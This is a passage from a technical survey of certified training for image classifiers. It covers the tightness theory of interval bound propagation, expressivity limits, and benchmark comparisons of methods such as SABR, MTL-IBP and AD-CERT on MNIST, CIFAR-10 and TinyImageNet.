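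For a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs of one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine the rest, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. Any two outputs must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or with exactly opposite patterns. For example, if the score for "cat" rises with one pixel and falls with another, the score for "dog" cannot rise with both.

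A network that breaks the sign rule can still have exact bounds if some of its weights are zero. For example, the outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ break the rule, but their bounds are exact if h₁ copies x₁ and h₂ copies x₂, because each input then has only one path to each output. This requires a separate hidden neuron for each input, so the hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input. The benefit of zero weights may also help explain the very sparse first-layer filters that Gowal and colleagues found after IBP training.

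In a ReLU network, the same formulas hold after deleting the neurons that are off, as long as the box is small enough that no neuron switches on or off within it. Deleting a neuron removes its paths, so a ReLU network can satisfy the condition with different sets of neurons in different regions. Extra layers make the condition stricter, because all paths through the layers have to agree in sign.

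### Tightness before training

An untrained network is far from meeting the condition. Its weights have random signs, so about half the paths between an input and an output are positive and half are negative. With n hidden neurons, the sum of the paths typically grows like √n because of cancellation, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues prove that the expected optimal width divided by the expected IBP width is

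τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A hidden layer of 500 neurons gives 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide.

In linear networks, tightness falls polynomially with width but exponentially with depth. For a network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, tightness is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋. With seven layers and n = 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP interval is at least 5,000 times too wide. Mao and colleagues measured the same two trends in untrained convolutional ReLU networks.

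ReLUs tighten interval bounds slightly because, on average, they switch off half the neurons, which has the same effect as halving the width. The bounds for a wide two-layer ReLU network are therefore √2 times as tight as those for a linear one. In simulations on MNIST, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a predicted 1.414.

The variance of the weights doesn't appear in any of these results, which is why IBP initialisation can stop the robust loss from exploding with depth without changing the tightness. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports an example of this explosion, in which the IBP loss of a seven-layer network before training was almost a hundred times that of a five-layer one. When Mao and colleagues used IBP initialisation, the robust loss barely changed as they added layers, while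 tightness fell exponentially. The bounds can therefore be very loose even when the loss at the start of training looks reasonable.

### How training raises tightness, and why it needs width

Suppose two paths between an input and an output contribute +3 and −1. The overall connection is 2, but IBP treats it as 4. Changing the paths to +2 and 0 halves the IBP width without changing the function. The ordinary loss stays the same but the robust loss falls, so gradient descent on the robust loss favors removing paths that cancel.

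Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. They show that tightness does not fall after a small gradient step on the part of the loss that comes from the box, which is the robust loss minus the ordinary loss. The proof assumes that all input–output pairs have the same tightness, and that a change in the weights has a much smaller relative effect on the true widths than on the IBP widths. For example, if the absolute values of the connections into each output add up to at most 1, an effect one fifth as large is small enough. The result depends heavily on this second assumption, which real networks may not satisfy, so the measurements on trained networks are better evidence. Mao and colleagues have since checked all their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

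Another theorem concerns looseness that training can't remove because a layer is too narrow. Suppose the data have d coordinates but vary in only k directions. A linear layer of width k can compress every data point and the next layer can restore it exactly, but the box around the point grows. For randomly oriented directions and large d, the radius of the IBP box grows by a factor of about 0.64k. Even the optimal box grows by a factor of about 0.8√k when k is also large. With k = 100, the factors are 64 and 8. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, it can copy each coordinate separately, and the box doesn't grow.

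The theorem is about reproducing data, whereas a classifier can discard most of its input. Still, it shows how width can lower tightness before training but improve it afterwards. A wide random layer has more paths that cancel, but training can remove them, whereas a narrow layer has to mix its inputs whatever its weights.

### Networks with 3 to 13 layers

To test these predictions, Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured certified accuracy on the training images to see how well each network could fit the data rather than how well it generalised. Accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network can represent more functions and so should fit better.

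Tightness moved the opposite way, dropping quickly as depth increased to seven layers and then rising again. Mao and colleagues conclude that in deeper networks IBP training has to restrict the weights more strongly to keep the bounds usable, and that the harm from this outweighs the benefit of the extra capacity. The explanation fits the theory, but depth can also make ordinary training harder, and the experiment has no ordinarily trained networks of the same depths for comparison. The result is consistent with the field's habit of using a seven-layer network.

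Mao and colleagues varied the width of the seven-layer network from half to 16 times the usual number of neurons. As width increased, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, with diminishing returns, while tightness gradually fell.

They also trained wider networks with several methods and certified the test images with a branch-and-bound verifier. These networks were four times the usual width on MNIST and twice on the other datasets. The table compares IBP with SABR, which runs IBP on a smaller box inside the perturbation region.

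| Data and radius | IBP, usual width | IBP, wider | SABR, usual width | SABR, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.10% | 98.23% | 98.20% | 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.26% | 93.35% | 93.38% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.85% | 56.18% | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.17% | 33.98% | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.46% | 19.92% | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but IBP at 8/255 got slightly worse. Most of the gains are below half a percentage point, too small to count for much individually, but the effect is believable because nine of the ten comparisons go the same way. Mao and colleagues point out that the gains are about as large as those from several years of work on new training methods, which partly reflects how slow that progress had been.

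Width mattered much more in small fully connected networks. On MNIST at 0.1, increasing the width of a network with six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and standard accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%. Tightness fell only from 0.871 to 0.803.

Depth and width may have such different effects because they change the number of paths through the network differently. In a network with L layers and n neurons in each hidden layer, nᴸ⁻¹ paths connect each input to each output. Doubling the width of a two-layer network doubles the number of paths whose signs must agree, whereas adding a layer multiplies it by n. A wider layer also gives the network more capacity to separate inputs. Mao and colleagues cite a related 2022 proof that IBP training of a sufficiently wide network reaches a global optimum with high probability.

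Making every hidden layer four times as wide multiplies the computation between hidden layers by 16. IBP still takes only twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, but by the operation count for fully connected networks, linear bounds on all layers would take 64 times as many as at the original width. Bounds that take little computation, such as IBP, make it practical to certify very wide networks during training.

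### What interval-certifiable networks can express

The sign condition limits what a given network can do with exact bounds, but it doesn't rule out that another network, perhaps a much larger one, could compute the same function with tight intervals.

Interval bounds can be much tighter for one network than for another that computes the same function. One example is the ramp that equals 1 below x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. If it is written as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), IBP bounds it on the interval [0, 2] by [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range of [0, 1]. If it is written as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), IBP returns [0, 1].

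Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. So for any accurate and robust trained network, there is another that is almost exactly as accurate and that IBP can certify nearly as well as an exact verifier could certify the original.

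Their construction cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each slice. A pair of ReLUs clips each network's output, as in the second version of the ramp, so the IBP error for that network is at most the height of its slice. They arrange the slices so that at most four add to the error.

This proves that such a network exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. The small networks are sums of local bumps on a grid over the input space. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two points per input value would have 2³⁰⁷² points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and other common activations with a smaller construction. It also shows that there is no efficient general way to build these networks.

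Allowing an error δ is essential. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. They require a certificate around each point for every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. A network with one hidden layer can be robust at all those radii, but IBP cannot prove this robustness for any ReLU network, however large.

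The function 1 − |x| is positive on [−a, a] whenever a is below 1, but IBP cannot always certify this. If a network computes the function as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 2a, because it bounds the two ReLUs separately and ignores that they can't both equal a at once. The certificate therefore fails from a = 1/2 onwards. Another network can bring that limit closer to 1, but no network can reach 1. This is because the function is 0 at both −1 and 1, and whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, IBP includes that output in its interval for some box strictly between them.

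Mirman and colleagues overstate their result when they say it explains the gap between certified and standard accuracy. Benchmarks fix a radius ε, and if images of different classes lie more than 2ε apart, the theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees a network that IBP can certify on all of them. The other result of Mirman and colleagues is closer to practice because it holds at a fixed radius. With one hidden layer, IBP cannot certify a radius of 0.5 on nine or more points two units apart that alternate between two classes. So some depth is necessary, even though more than seven layers did not help on CIFAR-10.

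Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions, but not for all of them. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* shows that IBP can be exact for any monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, and that the linear relaxations can also be exact for convex ones such as |x|. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot be exact for max(x, y) on every box, however the network is written. For example, max(x, y) has a maximum of 1 on the unit square, but when it is written as y + ReLU(x − y), IBP gives an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5.

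Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that even bounding all the neurons of a layer together can leave an arbitrarily large error. But unlike single-neuron relaxations, these joint relaxations can be made exact by adding a moderate number of well-chosen neurons to the network without changing its function. They also take much more computation, so they are unlikely to be practical for training soon.

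These limits apply to calculations with real numbers. For the floating-point numbers that computers use, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that every suitably rounded function has a network whose IBP bounds match the function's range with no error δ. Here too, the theorem shows only that the network exists. Interval bounds therefore do not necessarily lead to poor certified accuracy, but none of this theory helps gradient descent find a good network of a practical size.

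### What tight intervals cost in standard accuracy

To measure tightness in networks of a practical size, Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer CIFAR-10 network in different ways. PGD is adversarial training without bounds, COLT is a certified training method that doesn't use IBP, and IBP-R uses IBP only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
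|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP intervals are still about 140 to 1,000 times too wide after adversarial training, but nearly exact after IBP training. At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises, so using bounds that are quick to compute means giving up some standard accuracy.

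Whether IBP training is worth the loss in standard accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, its standard accuracy is 15.4 points lower than COLT's, and it certifies 9.4 points fewer images. At 8/255, its standard accuracy is 9.5 points lower, but it certifies 4.3 points more. Even COLT is 17.6 points below adversarial training at 8/255, so much of the loss at large radii seems to come from training for certifiability rather than from IBP.

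A finer sweep on a three-layer network showed the same change. For ε up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the restrictions that tightened the bounds also lowered certified accuracy. From 0.01 (about 2.6/255), tighter bounds went with higher certified accuracy. This is another reason IBP beats tighter relaxations mostly at large radii.

Tightness alone does not measure how good a network is. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared tightness with certified accuracy across more training methods. In one setting, the ranking by certified accuracy was exactly the reverse of the ranking by tightness, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. In other settings, networks with similar tightness had very different certified accuracies.

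Mao and colleagues also found that tightness after training depends mainly on the size of the box that IBP propagates, and much less on the perturbation radius ε. With SABR at ε = 2/255, shrinking the propagated box improved both standard and certified accuracy until its radius was about 40% of ε, where tightness fell below 0.5. At small radii, IBP training on the full box therefore makes the intervals tighter than certification requires, which lowers accuracy.

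## 2020 to 2026: partial bounds in training and precise verification afterwards

Full IBP training makes a network's intervals nearly exact, but at small radii it reduces accuracy more than certification requires. From 2020 onwards, researchers developed losses that bound only part of the network, or only part of the box around an image. Such a loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so the proof has to come from a slow, precise verifier that runs once after training.

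Random projections and SingleProp had already used unsound estimates during training, but to save time. The newer losses use them to improve accuracy, and usually take longer to compute than IBP.

The verifiers use branch and bound. They pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Within each case that neuron is linear, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. On the two-neuron network, it would arrive at the same four cases that gave the exact range by hand. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the method is practical only for networks that need few splits.

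Networks trained only on adversarial attacks are hard to certify. *CTBENCH* reports that a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten test images for these networks. The methods below combine an attack with enough bound computation during training for the verifier to finish.

### COLT: an attack inside the relaxation

Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced COLT in 2020. It trains the network in stages, starting with ordinary adversarial training. In each later stage it freezes one more of the early layers and does the following for every image:

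1. Enclose everything the frozen layers can output on the box in a zonotope, the shape that DiffAI could also use.
2. Run PGD inside the zonotope to find the point that most increases the loss of the remaining layers.
3. Update the remaining layers on that point.

The point may not be reachable from any real input. Training on it still helps, because a verifier that uses the same relaxation cannot rule it out. The frozen layers aren't updated, so no gradient from the main loss passes back through the relaxation. The jumps and curves that make tight relaxations hard to train with therefore matter much less.

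The staged schedule takes a lot of computation. A zonotope for a CIFAR-10 image starts with 3,072 directions, one per input value, and gains another for every unstable neuron. Each stage is also a separate training run, and later stages cannot correct the layers that earlier stages froze. In the earlier tightness comparison on CIFAR-10, COLT certified more images than IBP at 2/255 (60.7% compared with 51.3%) but fewer at 8/255. *CTBENCH* covers only methods based on IBP, so it has no timings for COLT.

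### A smaller box, or fewer layers

SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2023, still uses IBP, but on a smaller box. It first runs PGD to find a point with a high loss, then draws a box of radius λε around that point, with λ below 1. If the box extends outside the allowed region, SABR moves it inwards before computing the IBP loss on it.

The two-neuron network shows why this can work. Its largest output over the full box is 2, and IBP gives an upper limit of 4. Suppose the attack finds the point (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. SABR then centres its box at (0.9, 0), where both neurons lie in [0.7, 1.1], so its upper limit on the output is 2.2. This is close to the true maximum because the box is small and contains (1, 0), where the output is 2. If the attack had stopped at (0, 0.5), the limit would have been 0.7, far below the true maximum.

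TAPS (2023), by Yuhao Mao and colleagues, splits the network into two parts. IBP bounds the early layers and passes a box of possible values to the later layers, and PGD searches that box for the worst point. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class because a verifier checks each margin separately. Unlike COLT, it trains all the layers together. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

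### Mixing an attack with IBP

Alessandro De Palma and colleagues proposed a simpler approach in work published in 2024. Their best-known loss, MTL-IBP, is

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss,

where the adversarial loss is the ordinary loss at the point that an attack finds, and α is between 0 and 1. Two related losses mix the same ingredients at other points in the calculation. CC-IBP averages the logit differences with weights 1 − α and α and then computes the cross-entropy. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

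loss = (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α.

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if it moves continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as α rises from 0 to 1, and always stays between the two. The true worst-case loss lies in the same range, so an expressive loss may be above or below it. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the size of its box serving as α.

The three mixtures differ most when the IBP bounds are very loose. Take two classes and a logit difference (wrong minus true) of −2 at the attacked point, which gives an adversarial loss of 0.127. With α = 0.01, the losses are:

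| Loss | IBP limit on the difference is 10 | IBP limit on the difference is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.142 | 8.02 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.226 | 10.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.133 | 0.139 |

When the IBP bound grows very large, it dominates the first two losses but hardly changes the third. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* shows this effect in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a short schedule and no warm-up. With every tuning tried, MTL-IBP produced a network on which IBP could certify almost nothing, while Exp-IBP reached nearly 20%. On the usual seven-layer network, with a warm-up and IBP initialisation, the bounds stay small and the choice of loss matters less. Kaulen and colleagues found that MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well at 2/255, with Exp-IBP slightly worse. At 8/255 the three were close, with MTL-IBP ahead.

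### Training time, verification time and accuracy

*CTBENCH* gives times and accuracies for the seven-layer network. The hours below are for one GPU, and each certified accuracy comes from a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Training, hours | Verification, hours | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
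| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 53 | 67.60% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 77.86% | 63.61% |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 | 74.44% | 61.27% |
| STAPS | 12.5 | 83 | 77.05% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 78.82% | 64.41% |

| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Training, hours | Verification, hours | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.1 | 5.3 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 5.8 | 5.6 | 48.25% | 32.59% |
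| SABR | 11.4 | 18 | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 9.2 | 11 | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 27.5 | 11.7 | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 6.1 | 15.6 | 54.28% | 35.41% |

The times in the two tables are not comparable, because the runs at 2/255 used a different type of GPU and fewer epochs.

The attacks account for much of the extra training time. At 8/255, adversarial training without bounds took 17.8 hours with ten-step attacks. MTL-IBP took about a third of that, even though it computes IBP bounds, because it works best at this radius with single-step attacks. TAPS is slow at 2/255 because it runs one attack per class through five of the network's six ReLU layers. At 8/255, its best setting runs the attack through only one ReLU layer.

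At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP achieve about eight points more certified accuracy than IBP and ten or more points more standard accuracy, but take two to three times as long to train. SABR also scores 6.5 points higher than CROWN-IBP and trains slightly faster. At this radius, running IBP on a smaller box was a better use of computation than tightening the bounds on the full box.

Verification took longer than training for almost every method, and the networks trained with partial bounds needed it. The next table shows how the share of certified images at 2/255 depends on the verifier. The last column gives the share of images still classified correctly under attack, which is an upper limit on the share that any verifier can certify.

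| Trained with | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

For the MTL-IBP network, IBP certifies only 62 of the 10,000 test images, while branch and bound certifies 6,441. The looser training leaves more images undecided, meaning that the attack fails but the verifier cannot prove that the network is robust. There are 328 such images for the MTL-IBP network and only 11 for the IBP network.

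The verifier can handle these networks because unstable neurons remain rare. *CTBENCH* estimates by sampling points in the box that at least 1.53% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable, and IBP gives an upper limit of 3.42%. The corresponding limits for the IBP network are 0.97% and 1.26%. The choice of branch-and-bound verifier makes little difference, since two of them gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255.

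### Why the benefit depends on the radius

At 8/255, every method except CROWN-IBP has a certified accuracy between 35.11% and 35.41%. The gains in standard accuracy are also smaller than at 2/255, and MTL-IBP is less than six points ahead of IBP.

The best settings in *CTBENCH* used more bounding at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255. For MTL-IBP, the best α was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, the best box had a radius of 0.3/255 at 2/255 and 5.6/255 at 8/255, making it almost 19 times as wide. At 2/255, SABR also shrank the box to 0.8 times its width after every ReLU, leaving about a quarter of the width after six ReLU layers.

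At a small radius, few neurons can switch on or off within the box, and the verifier can consider the on and off cases separately for those that do. The network can then keep paths whose contributions cancel, which are useful for classification even though they make IBP's intervals loose. At a large radius, many more neurons would become unstable, and the number of cases could grow beyond what the verifier can handle. The network then needs the strong restrictions that IBP training imposes, so there is little to gain from using partial bounds in training.

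The tightness measurements in *CTBENCH* fit this account. Lower tightness was associated with higher certified accuracy at the smaller radius for each dataset (0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10), but not reliably at the larger radii (0.3 and 8/255).

Too little bounding also hurts certified accuracy. As the weight on the IBP loss falls from a high value, standard and certified accuracy both rise at first. Past some point, standard accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy collapses. The best setting lies just before the collapse, so these methods need careful tuning.

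At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points to the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy, because the network stays correct under attack on only 36.02% of the images. The gap between kinds of network is larger. The strongest adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* stayed correct under attack on 42.48% of the images, although it is unknown how many of those are truly robust.

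### ForwAbs: the widths without the bounds

IBP's two network evaluations, one with W and one with |W|, add little to the time of an attack with many steps but a lot to that of a one-step attack. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* proposes ForwAbs, a penalty that needs only the evaluation with |W|. It starts from the width of the input box and multiplies by one matrix after another:

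d₁ = 2ε|W₁|1, dₖ = |Wₖ|dₖ₋₁,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The training loss is the adversarial loss plus λ times the sum of the entries of the last d, with λ now the weight of the penalty.

These are the widths IBP would give if every ReLU were always on. A ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it, so the ForwAbs width is at least as large as the IBP width. In the two-neuron network, d₁ is (4, 4) and d₂ is 8, compared with an IBP width of 4 and a true width of 2.

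ForwAbs can replace the IBP loss to keep intervals small. On the 18-layer network at 8/255, it lowered the IBP loss to about the same level as MTL-IBP, in markedly less time per epoch. An ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not lower the loss that far, even at high strength.

It can also prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks in which the network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training. The 18-layer network, trained on the simplest one-step attack, failed this way about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding ForwAbs, MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the failure at both radii.

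ForwAbs does not bound any margin, so it cannot certify an image or replace the IBP loss as an estimate of the worst case. Its formula doesn't contain the image, so for given weights the penalty is the same for every input and cannot concentrate on images near the decision boundary. The penalty also doesn't account for neurons that are switched off, although switching neurons off is one of the main ways IBP training tightens bounds. ForwAbs matched the IBP loss of MTL-IBP in a setting where IBP could certify almost nothing. The evidence supports using ForwAbs to resist known attacks, but there is little evidence on whether it could produce certified networks.

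### How much of the progress survives retuning

Papers on certified training usually copied older methods' results from earlier publications, which had used different training schedules, less tuning and weaker verifiers. For *CTBENCH*, Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev put the methods into one program and retuned them all, using the same network and verifier for every method and one training schedule per dataset and radius.

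They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. Some programs used one set of means and standard deviations to compute the attack and another to compute the ordinary loss, so the attacked network was slightly different from the one being trained. The correction made it possible to combine the ordinary loss with the robust loss, which improved results at small radii.

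The table compares the certified accuracy of the best partial-bound method with that of IBP, first as published and then after retuning.

| Data and radius | Lead over IBP, published | Lead over IBP, retuned | Share of the lead that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points | 59% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points | 81% |
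| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points | 28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points | 96% |

The newer methods kept most of their lead over IBP at the smaller radii but lost more than two thirds of it at the larger ones (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10). On MNIST at 0.3, running IBP in the new program with the old settings raised its certified accuracy only from 93.10% to 93.18%. Tuning then raised it to 93.80%, a gain of 0.62 points, which is more than the lead previously reported for the newer methods.

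Even MTL-IBP's remaining lead over IBP at 8/255 may be due to chance. Over three random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% with a standard deviation of 0.18, and IBP averaged 34.99% with a standard deviation of 0.28.

CROWN-IBP also performed better than its reputation suggested. After retuning, it reached 22.14% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, higher than IBP, SABR and TAPS and close to STAPS, but well below MTL-IBP's 27.73%.

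The methods fail on many of the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the six retuned networks. If the networks' failures were independent, the expected number would be 766. At 2/255, the actual number was 2,350 and the expected number was 35. Some images seem to be hard for IBP-based training in general, so combining these methods would help less than it would if their failures were independent.

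### Comparing whole trade-off curves

*CTBENCH* tuned each method mainly for certified accuracy and reports one network per setting. But a user may prefer a network with slightly lower certified accuracy and much higher standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network from the same search beat it on one accuracy without doing worse on the other.

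They searched for these networks with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. They ran three searches of 100 trials for each method. The searches covered settings that earlier papers had fixed, such as the type of optimiser, the number of ordinary epochs at the start and the radius of the attack. They excluded networks of little practical interest, such as those with a standard accuracy below 60% at 2/255.

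Running branch and bound on every trial would have taken far too long, so the search scored trials with quick verifiers and used branch and bound only for the networks on the front. The quick scores are a good guide at 8/255, where their ranking of the MTL-IBP networks on the front had a correlation of 0.98 with the branch-and-bound ranking. At 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some of the best MTL-IBP networks there.

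The table gives one network from each front for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Standard accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Standard accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

When Kaulen and colleagues merged the four methods' fronts at a radius of 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained. SABR was better at high standard accuracy, with one network reaching 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the merged front, and the differences between them were modest throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

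The largest revision was to CROWN-IBP at 2/255, which gained almost four points of certified accuracy and nearly nine of standard accuracy over its *CTBENCH* result. Kaulen and colleagues ran it without loss fusion and used the search to set the linear bound's weight at the end of the warm-up. A high weight worked best at 2/255 and a weight near zero at 8/255, consistent with the earlier finding that tighter bounds help mainly at small radii. Both IBP and CROWN-IBP also improved when the ordinary loss kept more weight during training, a part of the original recipe that later papers had dropped.

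These figures are optimistic because the main searches used the test set to choose settings and trained each candidate only once, so a lucky run could reach the front. The search range may also have held SABR back at 8/255. It capped the relative size of SABR's box at 0.5, while *CTBENCH* had found 0.7 best at that radius. A larger training radius could partly make up for the cap.

The comparison took a lot of computation. The table lists the tuning time and the average verification time per image for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, measured on a single high-end GPU.

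| Method | Tuning, 2/255 | Verification per image, 2/255 | Tuning, 8/255 | Verification per image, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 hours | 7.4 s | 159 hours | 13.7 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 hours | 27.1 s | 457 hours | 9.1 s |
| SABR | 227 hours | 52.0 s | 297 hours | 15.5 s |
| MTL-IBP | 237 hours | 47.4 s | 340 hours | 11.7 s |

Tuning MTL-IBP at 2/255 averaged about 47 minutes per trial over 300 trials. Verifying one of the resulting networks on all 10,000 test images took about 131 hours, more than 160 times as long as one trial. On TinyImageNet, tuning alone took about 1,500 hours for every method except IBP, which took 758. Kaulen and colleagues warn that needing this much computing time could limit the field to groups with large computing clusters. They suggest that researchers aim for networks that quick verifiers can certify, instead of giving slow verifiers more and more time.

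### Learning from a robust teacher

An adversarially trained network is more accurate than a certified one of the same size, and two methods from 2026 try to pass some of that accuracy on. Melis and colleagues call theirs AD-CERT. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then freeze it and train a student of the same architecture with the loss

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the original image, student on the attacked image) + α × IBP loss.

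KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. AD-CERT differs from MTL-IBP only in the adversarial term. It trains the student to match the teacher's clean-image probabilities at the attacked point, instead of training it to give the true class a probability of 1 there.

With true labels, the adversarial term keeps falling as the margin between the classes grows, so it has no minimum. With a teacher that assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the term is lowest at a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother. It may also remove a reason for the weights to grow, which would help the IBP term, but they don't test this separately.

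The other method, CC-DIST, comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. It trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. The table compares both methods with the retuned MTL-IBP of Kaulen and colleagues and with SortNet, a 2022 network that doesn't use ReLUs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard, certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: standard, certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: standard, certified |
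|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55%, 64.60% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| SortNet | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% | 25.69%, 18.18% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network here on CIFAR-10, but its leads of about half a point are similar to the variation between random seeds. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues has a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's. Melis and colleagues claim the best result on that dataset too, but they compared AD-CERT with the *CTBENCH* figures instead.

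In a comparison with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. CC-DIST certified 59.80% of the images in this test, compared with 64.60% in its own paper. The most important settings matched that paper's, so Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap.

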